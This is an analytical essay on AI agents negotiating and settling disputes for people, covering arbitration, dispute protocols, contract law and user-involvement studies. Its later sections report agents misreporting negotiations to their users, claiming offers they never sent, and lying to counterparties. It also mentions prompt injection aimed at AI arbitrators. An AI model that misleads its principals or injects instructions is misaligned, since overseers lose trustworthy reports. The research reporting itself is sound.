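The agents wait for the slower human, but never past the deadline. A shared deadline therefore has to be longer than one for a single person. If the seller takes an hour on average and the buyer takes two, both answer within two hours only 55% of the time, but within six hours 95% of the time. Time zones matter too. A six-hour pause that starts at 9 a.m. in London ends at 7 a.m. in Los Angeles, when Ben may still be asleep.

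The humans' answers should stay sealed until both arrive or the deadline passes. Otherwise, the buyer could wait for the seller to accept 120 and then refuse 125. Even with sealed answers, the humans face a volunteer's dilemma, since each may refuse and hope that the other gives way. If both know each other's true limits and randomise in equilibrium, the chance that neither gives way is only 1.6%. The comparable figure was 14% when each agent could wait for the other to ask. Interrupting both people at the start lowers the figure because neither can avoid the interruption by holding back, but it uses 10 worth of their attention every time.

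An agent could say it is consulting its human just to freeze the other side's offer while it stalls, so each side should probably get only one such pause per negotiation. It could also claim to have asked its human when it hasn't. If the human must sign refusals as well as acceptances, on a screen the agent doesn't control, the other side can tell a real "no" from a question that nobody answered.

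## Mediators, arbitrators and disputes after the deal

If the bicycle's buyer and seller still can't agree after answering their agents' questions, they can turn to a mediator, whose suggestions they can refuse, or an arbitrator, whose ruling binds them.

The outsider's job depends on when the dispute arises. If the seller asks 130 for a bicycle and the buyer offers 110, they have a dispute over terms. Neither price is factually correct, so the outsider looks for one that both could accept. A dispute over performance comes after the deal. Suppose the buyer pays 120, takes the bicycle home and finds that the gears slip, although the seller listed it as being in good working order. The outsider then has to establish what the seller promised and whether she delivered it.

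A mediator can help two sides agree on terms by collecting their answers in confidence. Suppose the mediator suggests a price of 120 and each side replies secretly. If both say yes, they have a deal. If only the buyer says yes, the mediator reports that there is no deal. The seller never learns that the buyer would have paid 120, so the buyer's answer doesn't weaken his position if they keep bargaining. But the mediator should make only one suggestion, because a side that expects a second one has a reason to refuse the first.

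An arbitrator's ruling can leave one side worse off than if there had been no sale, so people who can easily walk away have little reason to accept binding arbitration over a price. Arbitration makes more sense when both sides need an agreement, as a city and its police force do, and most of the evidence on it comes from disputes of that kind.

### How an arbitrator changes the offers

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any terms. Suppose both agents expect a ruling halfway between their last offers. With the seller at 138 and the buyer at 102, the price would be 120. If the seller first came down to 130, the price would be 116, so each 1 the seller concedes lowers the price by 0.5. The buyer has the same reason not to concede. Agents that might have settled on their own stop making concessions, which researchers call the chilling effect.

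In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens suggested a remedy, now known as final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's last offer unchanged. An extreme offer then risks losing to a more reasonable one.

For example, the arbitrator might pick whichever offer is closer to the price she considers fair. The agents think that price is equally likely to be anywhere from 110 to 130. The table shows what the seller can expect if the buyer stays at 102.

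| Seller's last offer | Price if the arbitrator splits the offers | Seller's chance of winning a final-offer ruling | Average price under final-offer arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 120 | 50% | 120 |
| 130 | 116 | 70% | 121.6 |
| 120 | 111 | 95% | 119.1 |

Lowering her offer from 138 to 130 now helps the seller, but lowering it to 120 would concede too much. The buyer can make the same calculation. If both make their best offers, the seller stops at 130 and the buyer at 110, still 20 apart. The less predictable the arbitrator is, the wider the gap. If the fair price could be anywhere from 100 to 140, they would stop at 140 and 100.

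Final-offer arbitration moderates the offers but doesn't necessarily produce a deal. Henry Farber and Harry Katz showed in 1979 that conventional arbitration can also push people to settle if they dislike risk and can't predict the ruling. The side that dislikes risk more tends to get the worse settlement. An AI agent's aversion to risk comes only from its principal's instructions, so a principal who can tolerate a bad ruling should tell the agent so.

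Fees also encourage settlement. If arbitration costs each side 5 and both expect the arbitrator to set a price of 120, the seller expects to keep 115 and the buyer expects to pay 125. Both would do better by settling at any price in between. Optimism can remove this range. If the seller expects a ruling of 126 and the buyer expects 114, the seller won't settle for less than 121 and the buyer won't pay more than 119.

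### Evidence from labour disputes

American states that ban strikes by police and firefighters often send pay disputes to arbitration, and studies of these cases support parts of Stevens's argument.

Arbitrators seem to split the difference. David Bloom had practising arbitrators decide hypothetical pay disputes and reported in 1986 that their rulings mostly tracked the midpoint of the two offers, with almost no sign that the facts mattered. But in a similar 1985 study by Max Bazerman and Henry Farber, arbitrators gave the offers less weight when the two were far apart, so an absurd demand gained less than it would have under a simple midpoint rule.

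Farber pointed out in 1981 that real rulings near the midpoint between the two sides' offers don't prove that arbitrators split the difference. If both sides place their offers around the settlement they expect the arbitrator to consider fair, that settlement will be near the midpoint anyway.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether using arbitration makes parties more likely to use it again. Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider found in 1978 that New York police and firefighters who had used the state's procedures for deadlocked negotiations were likely to use them again. Richard Butler and Ronald Ehrenberg reanalysed the data in 1981 and found that this pattern held only in the early years and later reversed.

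Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom found that police unions in New Jersey won about two thirds of final-offer cases. The arbitrators appeared to apply the same standards as in conventional cases. A more likely explanation than bias is that the unions made more cautious offers, perhaps because they disliked risk more than their employers did. A high win rate can therefore mean that an agent is asking for too little.

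The strongest evidence against Stevens comes from a 1992 laboratory experiment in which Ashenfelter, Farber and two colleagues compared bargaining under several kinds of arbitration. People failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration. They failed much less often when there was no arbitrator and a dispute left them with nothing.

So a marketplace that wants agents to settle on their own should probably worry more about making arbitration too cheap than about which type it uses. Agents may respond differently from people, though, and a language model could exploit an arbitrator who predictably picks the midpoint more consistently than a union negotiator would. For Ana and Ben, the two types of arbitration are the same, because the arbitrator can't choose a compromise between Tuesday and Thursday.

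### A software arbiter for prices

A program can also act as the outsider. In *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, describes one that sets a price between two agents. It is ordinary code, so the same inputs always give the same result.

The buyer's side submits a sealed mandate that describes the product and states the maximum the buyer will pay. The seller's side submits the minimum the seller will accept. The arbiter caps the buyer's maximum at the catalogue price. If the seller's minimum is no higher than the capped maximum, the arbiter returns the price halfway between them. Otherwise it returns "no agreement".

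In Hodjat's example, a travel package has a catalogue price of 1,050 dollars, the seller's floor is 910 and the buyer's ceiling is 1,000. The price is set at 955, halfway between the two limits. The buyer has to approve this offer separately before the system holds any money. Since he can still refuse, the program acts as a mediator towards him, while the seller has already committed to her bid. If the buyer's ceiling were 900, below the seller's floor, there would be no agreement.

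Language models can look for sellers and start a negotiation, but they can't set prices. Hodjat argues that models are often too kind and trusting to bargain over binding prices. This restriction would at least have protected the GPT-4.1 sellers that o3 persuaded to sell at a loss.

It doesn't protect against people who misstate their limits. Apart from the catalogue cap, it is the sealed-price rule from Chatterjee and Samuelson's model, in which buyers gain by understating their limits and sellers by overstating theirs. Suppose the buyer of the bicycle would pay 140 and thinks an honest seller's floor could be anywhere from 60 to 140. If he reports 140, he always gets the bicycle and gains 20 on average. If he reports 113, he misses a third of the sales, but his average gain rises to almost 27. The average combined gain of buyer and seller falls from 40 to about 35. Hodjat acknowledges that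 the formula doesn't guarantee honest bids.

The seller can also gain by raising the catalogue price. In Hodjat's example, a buyer with a ceiling of 1,200 would pay 980, but would pay 1,055 if the seller first raised the catalogue price from 1,050 to 1,200. Competition limits both tricks for sellers. When several companies bid for the same trip, one that adds 20 to its floor raises its offer by 10 and may lose the customer.

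The price also reveals the other side's limit. A buyer who reported 1,000 and got an offer of 955 can double the price, subtract his ceiling and find that the seller's floor is 910. He can then refuse, come back with a ceiling of 910 and pay exactly that. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a later hotel demonstration that restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking. A guest might still get around this by shifting the dates slightly or using a second account. A binding mandate would prevent the buyer from refusing and trying again, but it would also remove his chance to catch a mistake by his agent.

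Both accounts come from a vendor and describe demonstrations, so there is no evidence yet of how real buyers and sellers would behave. The formula also uses only price, so it couldn't have produced the deal in which the buyer pays 25 extra for delivery. Cognizant calls the arbiter "a minimum viable implementation, not a complete solution". I think it is most useful for cheap, standard goods with several competing sellers, where the parties gain little by misstating their limits and speed matters more than a perfect answer.

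### When the gears slip

After a sale, the agents may have a complete record of what they did, but the people they acted for may still disagree about whether it was right. A signed log could prove that Matt Robb's agent gave a buyer his address, but not that Robb meant "always allow" to cover sharing it.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, a whole procedure built around this distinction. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has no standing as a standard and expires in March 2027. Its only author is Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, who credits it partly to a brainstorming session with a panel of agents.

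The procedure covers sales between American businesses, so suppose that a bicycle shop bought the bicycle with the slipping gears from a dealer.

1. The shop's agent notices the problem and flags it. The flag has no legal effect. The shop has 72 hours to act on it for a smaller purchase, or 14 days for a larger one.
2. The shop files a dispute and pays a fee of 10% of the price, within set limits. Its agent can't do this, although the shop can appoint someone such as a lawyer to file for it.
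3. The payment stays in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it until the dispute is over.
4. If code can check the complaint, code decides it. Examples are a log that someone has altered or an agent that acted after its authority had expired.
5. If the complaint is about meaning or quality, a panel decides. Software picks the panel at random from a list that the parties accepted in advance. AI arbitrators have four hours to decide disputes over smaller purchases, up to 1,000 dollars. Humans have 24 hours for larger ones.
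6. The panel releases the money to the seller, refunds the buyer or divides it. Either side can appeal once, at one and a half times the original fee.

Whether code can settle a dispute or it needs judgement depends on how well the buyer wrote the order. A program can check whether the listing gives the right frame size, but not whether the bike "rides well". Stone warns that settling more than 90% of disputes automatically is a target, not a guarantee. Stone also estimates that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online court with crowd-sourced jurors, depend on an unclear specification, but the draft's only reference for Kleros is the project's homepage. One member of the agent panel guessed that a typical order has a 35–45% chance of containing good enough checks, and another guessed 25%.

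The filing fee deters only very weak complaints. A winner gets it back, and a loser who brought no new evidence forfeits all of it. The fee on a 120-dollar bicycle is 12 dollars, so a buyer seeking a full refund gains on average by filing if the chance of winning is above 9%, ignoring the time it takes. On a 2-dollar purchase, the minimum fee of 1 dollar raises that threshold to 33%.

If a panel has five AI arbitrators that are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. The panel is no better than one arbitrator if all five run on the same model and make the same errors. Stone recommends drawing arbitrators from different operators and model providers. An agent could also hide an instruction to the AI arbitrators in its evidence, much as Inject+Voss did to its opponents, but Stone's list of security risks doesn't include this.

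The draft also contradicts itself on what happens if the arbitrators are late. Its table of deadlines gives the buyer a refund, but the text says a missed deadline must not silently decide the case and recommends keeping the money in escrow while another panel takes over. Under the table's rule, a buyer with a weak case would gain by overloading the arbitrators for four hours. The text gives this danger as its reason, so Stone probably intended the text's version, but two developers could build incompatible systems from the same document.

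### Letting agents file

An earlier proposal, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), gives agents more power by letting them file claims, submit evidence and answer each other themselves. Kotecha works at Consulate, which runs the first version of the system. This proposal is also an individual draft, with an expiry date of 17 April 2026.

| | Stone's protocol | Kotecha's protocol |
|---|---|---|
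| Who files | The principal or an appointed delegate | The agent |
| Who decides | Code, AI arbitrators or human arbitrators | AI or human neutrals |
| Methods | Automatic decision or arbitration | Arbitration, mediation, expert determination or a mixture |
| Deadlines | Mostly fixed in the protocol | Mostly left to the rules the parties agreed |

Companies benefit from having a choice of ways to settle a dispute. Two companies arguing over a service that responded too slowly can use expert determination, in which a specialist works out how long the delay was and applies a formula from their contract. Companies that want to keep working together can try mediation first and go to arbitration only if it fails.

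Letting agents file complaints saves people time, but an agent could file hundreds with almost no effort. Under Kotecha's rules, a service may rule against a side that doesn't reply, so somebody whose agent was switched off for a week could lose a case without hearing of it. A reasonable compromise would let agents file only complaints that code can check, up to an amount their principal has approved, and require the service to notify a person before ruling against them by default.

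The draft needs more work as a legal document. Kotecha says binding decisions would be enforceable under the "Federal Dispute Act", apparently meaning the Federal Arbitration Act, the main American law on enforcing arbitration agreements.

### Who has to keep an agent's promise?

Most American states have had a rule for contracts between programs since around 2000. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the act, and New York has its own law on electronic transactions. The act applies only if both parties have agreed to do business electronically, which a court can infer from their behaviour.

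So the buyer can't get out of a sale merely because he was asleep when his agent agreed to it. But section 14 leaves other questions to ordinary contract law, such as what the terms mean and what happens if the agent ignored its instructions.

When a human representative ignores instructions, the law of agency distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal allowed. Apparent authority is what the other side could reasonably believe the principal allowed, based on something the principal did. Suppose a seller privately tells her representative to take no less than 125, but presents him to buyers as the person in charge of the sale. If he sells for 110, she probably has to honour the deal.

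A court might reach the same result for an AI agent, though agency law doesn't fit software well. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, and a tool can't hold authority of its own. Either way, the loss tends to fall on the principal, who can avoid it by making the limit visible. If the marketplace shows buyers that every sale needs her approval, or her agent presents a signed mandate, buyers can't reasonably believe that it may sell freely. Whether she can recover the missing 15 from the company that supplied the agent depends largely on the company's terms and on consumer law.

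In 2024, the UN trade-law body UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that binds nobody until a country turns it into its own law. Under the model law, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it to take them, unless the parties have agreed on another rule. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

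Under that provision, a buyer probably couldn't insist on a deal if the seller's agent offered a 120 bicycle for 1.20. At a price of 95 the answer is much less clear, because the buyer can't know that this is below the seller's limit.

Courts have already dealt with such a mistake between programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed them, and Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to. To decide the question of mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs only followed their code. That test is hard to apply to a language model, since nobody wrote the price it offers into its code.

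These rules also expose a weakness in Stone's main example. A business asks its agent for a hotel in Portland, meaning Oregon, and the agent books one in Maine for 250 dollars. The panel splits the money, giving 175 dollars to the buyer and 75 to the hotel. The buyer also forfeits half the filing fee, so it loses 87.50 dollars in total. But the hotel appears to have supplied what the agent ordered, and under ordinary contract law the buyer would most likely bear the whole cost of its agent's misunderstanding. Parties can agree to a more forgiving rule, but a hotel may not want to.

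The parties also have to agree to arbitration. Stone's protocol has principals sign their consent before using an agent, though Stone notes that a court might still refuse to enforce that agreement. National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes another approach, the Legal Context Protocol. It ties a fingerprint of the contract terms to the payment and lets the parties name the governing law and a way to settle disputes. The fingerprint helps prove which terms applied, but not whether they were enforceable.

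### AI arbitrators today

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), one of the largest arbitration bodies, supports that protocol and has its own AI arbitrator. The AAA and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) introduced the service in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without a hearing. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the model was trained on more than 1,500 annotated construction rulings. The service now also handles commercial cases, according to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*.

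Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a human still makes the final decision. The software summarises the evidence, both sides comment on the summaries, and the software drafts a ruling. A human arbitrator, whom the software selects from the AAA's list, can approve, edit or rewrite the draft. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

Both sides have to opt in. They can pause the case for 30 days to try mediation, or agree at the start that the ruling will be only advisory. An advisory ruling could suit principals who want an outside opinion before they compromise. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) explains that the Resolution Simulator predicts a result from one side's documents alone. That could correct a principal's optimism, but it might also reinforce it, because the prediction is based only on her own account.

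There is little evidence on how well the service works. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, reported that the service hadn't issued any rulings by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. The AAA advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. It describes similar figures for construction cases as early results, but doesn't say how many cases they come from. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports another AAA estimate, that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which would be a much larger time saving. If everyone used all the time the rules allow, even a case without a counterclaim would take more than nine weeks.

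A similar Canadian service is meant for smaller disputes. ADR Chambers (2026) announced in August that its system, aiADR, decides the case and a human arbitrator then checks that the reasoning is sound. The service charges a fixed fee and promises a result in less than two months. The human role appears narrower than at the AAA, where the arbitrator is supposed to decide the case, not just review a decision. However, a busy arbitrator given a persuasive draft may treat the two tasks in much the same way.

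Other established arbitration bodies have mostly issued guidance or nothing. Mondaq found no express provisions on AI in the rules of the London, Singapore and International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) bodies. *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026) reports that the ICC is preparing a framework that leaves the decision with the human arbitrator. Bloomberg Government describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, an American court case, as the first case about whether an arbitrator who drafts a ruling with AI has outsourced his job.

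None of this is practical for a dispute over a bicycle. Filing a claim with the AAA's service costs 2,500 dollars, about 20 times the price of the bicycle. Even with a 60% chance of winning, a claim would have to be worth more than about 4,200 dollars to justify the fee, unless the loser has to pay it. A private buyer whose bicycle has slipping gears will do better to use the marketplace's complaints process, ask the card company for a refund or write to the seller.

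## What human involvement costs and what it gains

Without affordable arbitration, the agents or the people they act for will have to settle most everyday disputes themselves. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that asking a person costs 5 and produces a correct answer. Recent experiments suggest that neither assumption always holds.

### What a user adds to a negotiation

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, the study in which agents divided firewood, food and water, is the most direct test so far. Its test system, PRESENT, runs the same negotiation in two versions. In one, the agent works alone from a written description of what its user wants. In the other, the user instructs the agent at the start, answers its questions and must approve the final deal. The other side's agent works alone in both versions.

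The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations in seven games, using eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. In five of the games, including a bicycle sale, the payoffs depended on a single number such as the price. In the other two, the sides divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently.

Sides with a user earned 13.7% more on average, where 100% is the highest average payout that either side reached in each game. The researchers also tried two less active users. One gave instructions at the start and then answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you". The other gave only such answers.

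| User's role | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the user | Misconduct towards the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% of games | 5.5% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| No user | | | 2.6% |

The passive user gained nothing, so the benefit comes from what the user says. An opening conversation alone produced about half of the benefit, and in a follow-up with four of the models it produced more than three quarters. A user with little time should probably spend it before the negotiation starts.

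The reason the user's comments help is less obvious, since an agent working alone already knew exactly what its user wanted. The transcripts suggest that the simulated user also coached its agent in bargaining. In one, it told the agent to open with a strong demand, concede water first and keep its priorities private. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents working alone, and usually conceded in smaller steps. A human seller might give worse advice, or none. Stronger agents may also need less advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0% from having a user, but Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be chance.

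The gains came from the five games in which every deal is worth the same total, so the counterparty lost what the user's side gained, unless the user also secured deals in negotiations that would otherwise have failed. Having a user made no significant difference in the two games where a better trade could have helped both sides. If the bicycle's buyer and seller both coached their agents, much of the advantage might cancel out, and both would have spent time on a longer negotiation. The main comparison didn't test this because only one side had a user.

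### Wishes that become limits

Agents sometimes present a flexible preference as a fixed limit, which the researchers call preference hardening. For example, a seller says she hopes to get 125, and her agent tells the buyer's agent that she can't go below 125. This happened in 2.9% of negotiations without a user and 17.4% with one. One user described its goal as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent to treat it that way, but the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable.

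The researchers didn't count this as misconduct, because hiding one's flexibility can be a legitimate tactic. But it barely improved the agents' results, and it can create an impasse where none existed. If the buyer's agent also presents a hoped-for 120 as a firm limit, the agents are stuck 5 apart, and somebody has to interrupt a person to find out that the limits weren't real.

### Why a final approval can fail

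Having a user raised misconduct towards counterparties from 2.6% to 5.5% of games. Most of it was false statements about the negotiation, such as overstating how far the other side had moved. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase.

Agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of games. Usually they misreported what had happened or left out an important alternative. Some claimed to have sent offers they hadn't sent, and one gave its user two minutes to object in a game with no time limit. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misconduct had essentially no relationship with payouts, so it looks more like a failure than a strategy.

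Requiring the user's final approval catches some of these errors. In a game about dividing books, hats and a ball, an agent told its user that the other side had offered both hats and the ball, when the offer didn't include the ball. Software outside the agent attached the true terms to the approval request, and the user rejected the deal, even though the agent blamed the difference on the system.

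In another game, two players were splitting 100 dollars. The user told its agent to offer 42, and to accept the other side's demand for 43 only if the other side rejected that offer. The agent accepted 43 immediately and then reported that the other side had "held firm". The approval request correctly showed 43, so the user consented.

An accurate approval screen shows a person the true terms of a deal, but her agent can still mislead her about how the negotiation went. The bicycle's seller might approve a price of 110 because her agent says the buyer won't go higher, when the agent never asked him. Nothing on the screen would look wrong, because 110 is above her minimum of 100.

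In a follow-up with four models, removing the consent step cut misconduct towards users from 13.4% to 4.3% and hardly affected payouts. Misconduct fell partly because the agents had one less report to get wrong. But the consent step is also a safeguard, and without it the user in the first example would have ended up without the ball. Letting users see the agents' whole conversation didn't reduce misreporting, though it may have helped users notice it. A short record compiled by ordinary software would be easier to check than a transcript. It could show the seller the buyer's highest offer and whether her agent had made the counteroffer she asked for.

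The users were simulated, which limits how far these results apply to people. Simulated users have exact preferences, answer every question and never get tired. The payout and misconduct results held when two other models played the user in two of the games, but those were simulations too. The misconduct figures also depend on a language model's judgement, which the researchers checked against one person's labels for 20 negotiations.

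### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested real people. They had 243 participants trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each player knowing only what the chips were worth to them. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined. A game lasted nine turns. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help:

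- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could send, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it.

All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see their choice.

In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI captured about 54% of the possible gains. Groups with access to a delegate captured about 8 percentage points more, while the adviser and coach made no detectable difference. The delegate's effect is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to play with or without AI, since the comparison group came from the earlier experiment.

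Participants were asked which AI they would use again: 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. People who preferred the adviser often said they liked staying in control.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the results to what they call a human filter. People ignored the AI's suggestions or made them more cautious, which reduced the gains from trade. Players with a coach kept their original decision to accept or decline an offer 96% of the time, whatever the coach advised.

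This explanation seems incomplete for the adviser. Players used it for 55% of their proposals, slightly more often than they used the delegate, and sent 71% of its suggestions unchanged. Accepted trades that began with the adviser created almost as much value as those from the delegate (3.20 against 3.29). The bigger difference was in the offers people made without AI, which created 3.11 per accepted trade in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. Perhaps the delegates' offers improved trading for everyone, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to play by hand in delegate games may have been better players.

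The experiment may also have put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage. The model took about 10 seconds to respond, and each proposal had a 60-second limit, so people had less time to consider its advice. A faster model might narrow the gap.

These results and PRESENT seem to conflict because they measured different things. In PRESENT, involving a user increased what one side earned, while the delegate's advantage was in the group's total. Together, the experiments suggest that involving people does more to win them a larger share than to find a better deal for everyone. In Project Deal, agents haggled over the prices of used items without any check-ins, and that kind of haggling mostly determines each side's share.

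Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate shows the user its move, then makes it after a short delay unless the user objects. This would let people who want control keep some of it, but it helps only if they don't feel obliged to check every move.

### Approving without reading

People may check each request less carefully as they get more of them. This approval fatigue is hard to avoid because agents produce so much material. In October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues estimated a reading load of half a working week for Anthropic's non-technical staff, though it differs widely between departments. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the weekly reading time by department, based on the study's assumed speed of 250 words a minute.

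| Department | Hours of reading a week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

There are only 168 hours in a week, so the engineers couldn't read it all even if they never slept.

Nobody needs to read everything, and questions about disputes would be a tiny part of it. The bicycle seller's overnight message takes less than half a minute to read at that speed. Deciding which messages deserve attention is harder. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. Some employees have built agents to sort the other agents' requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that work of this kind, which includes managing and monitoring agents, grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude.

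There is little direct evidence on how often people approve requests without reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Likewise, players who sent the adviser's suggestions unchanged may have examined them first. Tech Trenches' *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?* reports that 41% of the 6,000 workers surveyed by Glean, a software company, said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain. This is closer to an admission of not checking, but the survey comes from a vendor and covered finished work rather than requests for approval.

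People who approve most requests can stop reading them carefully. If 93 requests in 100 should be approved, someone who approves all of them unread is right 93% of the time. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia warns that an AI system may work reliably for months, until employees are used to checks that rarely change anything. They are still expected to step in and take responsibility when it fails.

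Experienced users may rely less on approvals and more on stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new Claude Code users approved all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. Relying on stepping in works better for code than for a sale, because a programmer can usually undo a change, while an accepted offer may be binding.

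Someone who approves everything is much like the passive user in PRESENT, who earned no more than an absent user and still got misleading reports in 8.6% of games.

### A hundred disputes

A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose agents settle 100 disputes and get 10 of them wrong. Each wrong settlement costs the two people 40 in total, and asking both of them about a dispute costs 10. If the agents ask about *n* disputes and people correct *k* errors, the total cost is

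10*n* + 40(10 − *k*).

Never asking a person costs 400, from 10 errors at 40 each. Asking about all 100 cases costs 1,000, at 10 per question, even if people correct every error. The agents could instead flag 20 doubtful cases and ask only about those, which costs 200. If the flagged cases include 8 of the 10 errors, the two missed errors add 80, for a total of 280. If they include only 4, the total rises to 440, which is more than never asking.

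Because a question uses up a quarter of what a correction saves, flagging is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the flagged cases are errors. This is the ask-or-act rule again, except that each question takes two people's attention. Flagging 20 cases at random would find two errors on average, for a total of 520. Agents that misunderstand their principals may not do much better than random, because they will be confident in cases they have wrong.

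The best policy also depends on how much an error costs. If the flags find 8 of the 10 errors, asking only about flagged cases is cheapest when an error costs between 25 and 400. Below that range the agents should never ask, and above it they should always ask, because the two errors the flags miss would cost more than the 80 extra questions.

These totals assume that people correct every error they see. The next table relaxes that assumption.

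| Policy | People correct all errors they see | Three quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Ask in 20 cases, including 8 errors | 280 | 360 | 440 |
| Ask in 20 cases, including 4 errors | 440 | 480 | 520 |

Even with the better flags, asking people is worthwhile only if they correct more than five of the eight errors. They may also overturn correct settlements. If they correct six of those errors but overturn two of the 12 correct settlements they see, the loss of 40 on each raises the total from 360 to 440.

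Misleading reports have a similar effect. If agents hide one error in seven from the people they ask, which is close to PRESENT's average rate of misconduct towards users, the total cost with the better flags rises from 280 to about 326. If they hide half, as Claude Haiku 4.5's rate would suggest, it rises to 440. These figures are pessimistic, because not every misleading report would hide an error.

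People's accuracy probably also depends on the policy. If agents always ask, only one request in ten contains an error, and people may get used to saying yes. With the better flags, two in five requests contain an error, so people can see that checking is worth the effort. The right-hand column is therefore more plausible for always asking than for selective asking.

Delay adds to the cost of every question. If there is a 5% chance that waiting for two people's answers loses a deal worth 40, each question costs another 2 on average. The total for always asking then rises from 1,000 to 1,200, while the total with the better flags rises only from 280 to 320. The agents can save attention by asking one person first. If that person's answer is enough in half of the 20 flagged cases, the total, leaving out delay, falls from 280 to 230. The other cases take longer because the agents ask the second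 person only after the first has answered.

### What the sums leave out

A settlement can be unfair without adding to these totals. If the bicycle sells for 105 instead of 120, the seller loses 15 and the buyer gains 15, so the pair is no worse off. A policy could therefore have low totals while one side's weaker agent keeps getting bad prices. The work of answering questions can also be uneven, for example if one person's agent asks far more often than the other's.

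Many people also want to decide for themselves, as the adviser's popularity suggests. Always asking costs 600 more than never asking, or 6 per dispute. It would still be better than never asking if each of the two people valued having a say at more than 3 per dispute. That seems unlikely for a routine meeting but quite likely for the sale of a family heirloom. Some decisions, such as whether to give out a home address, belong to the person even if the agent would nearly always get them right.

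Finally, agents can learn what people want from their answers. Suppose the agents always ask during the first 100 disputes, and the answers halve their error rate afterwards. Without any further questions, each later batch of 100 then costs 200 instead of 400, so the extra 600 spent on the first batch is recovered after three more. This favours asking often at first and less later, provided people's preferences stay fairly stable and they read the early questions before answering.
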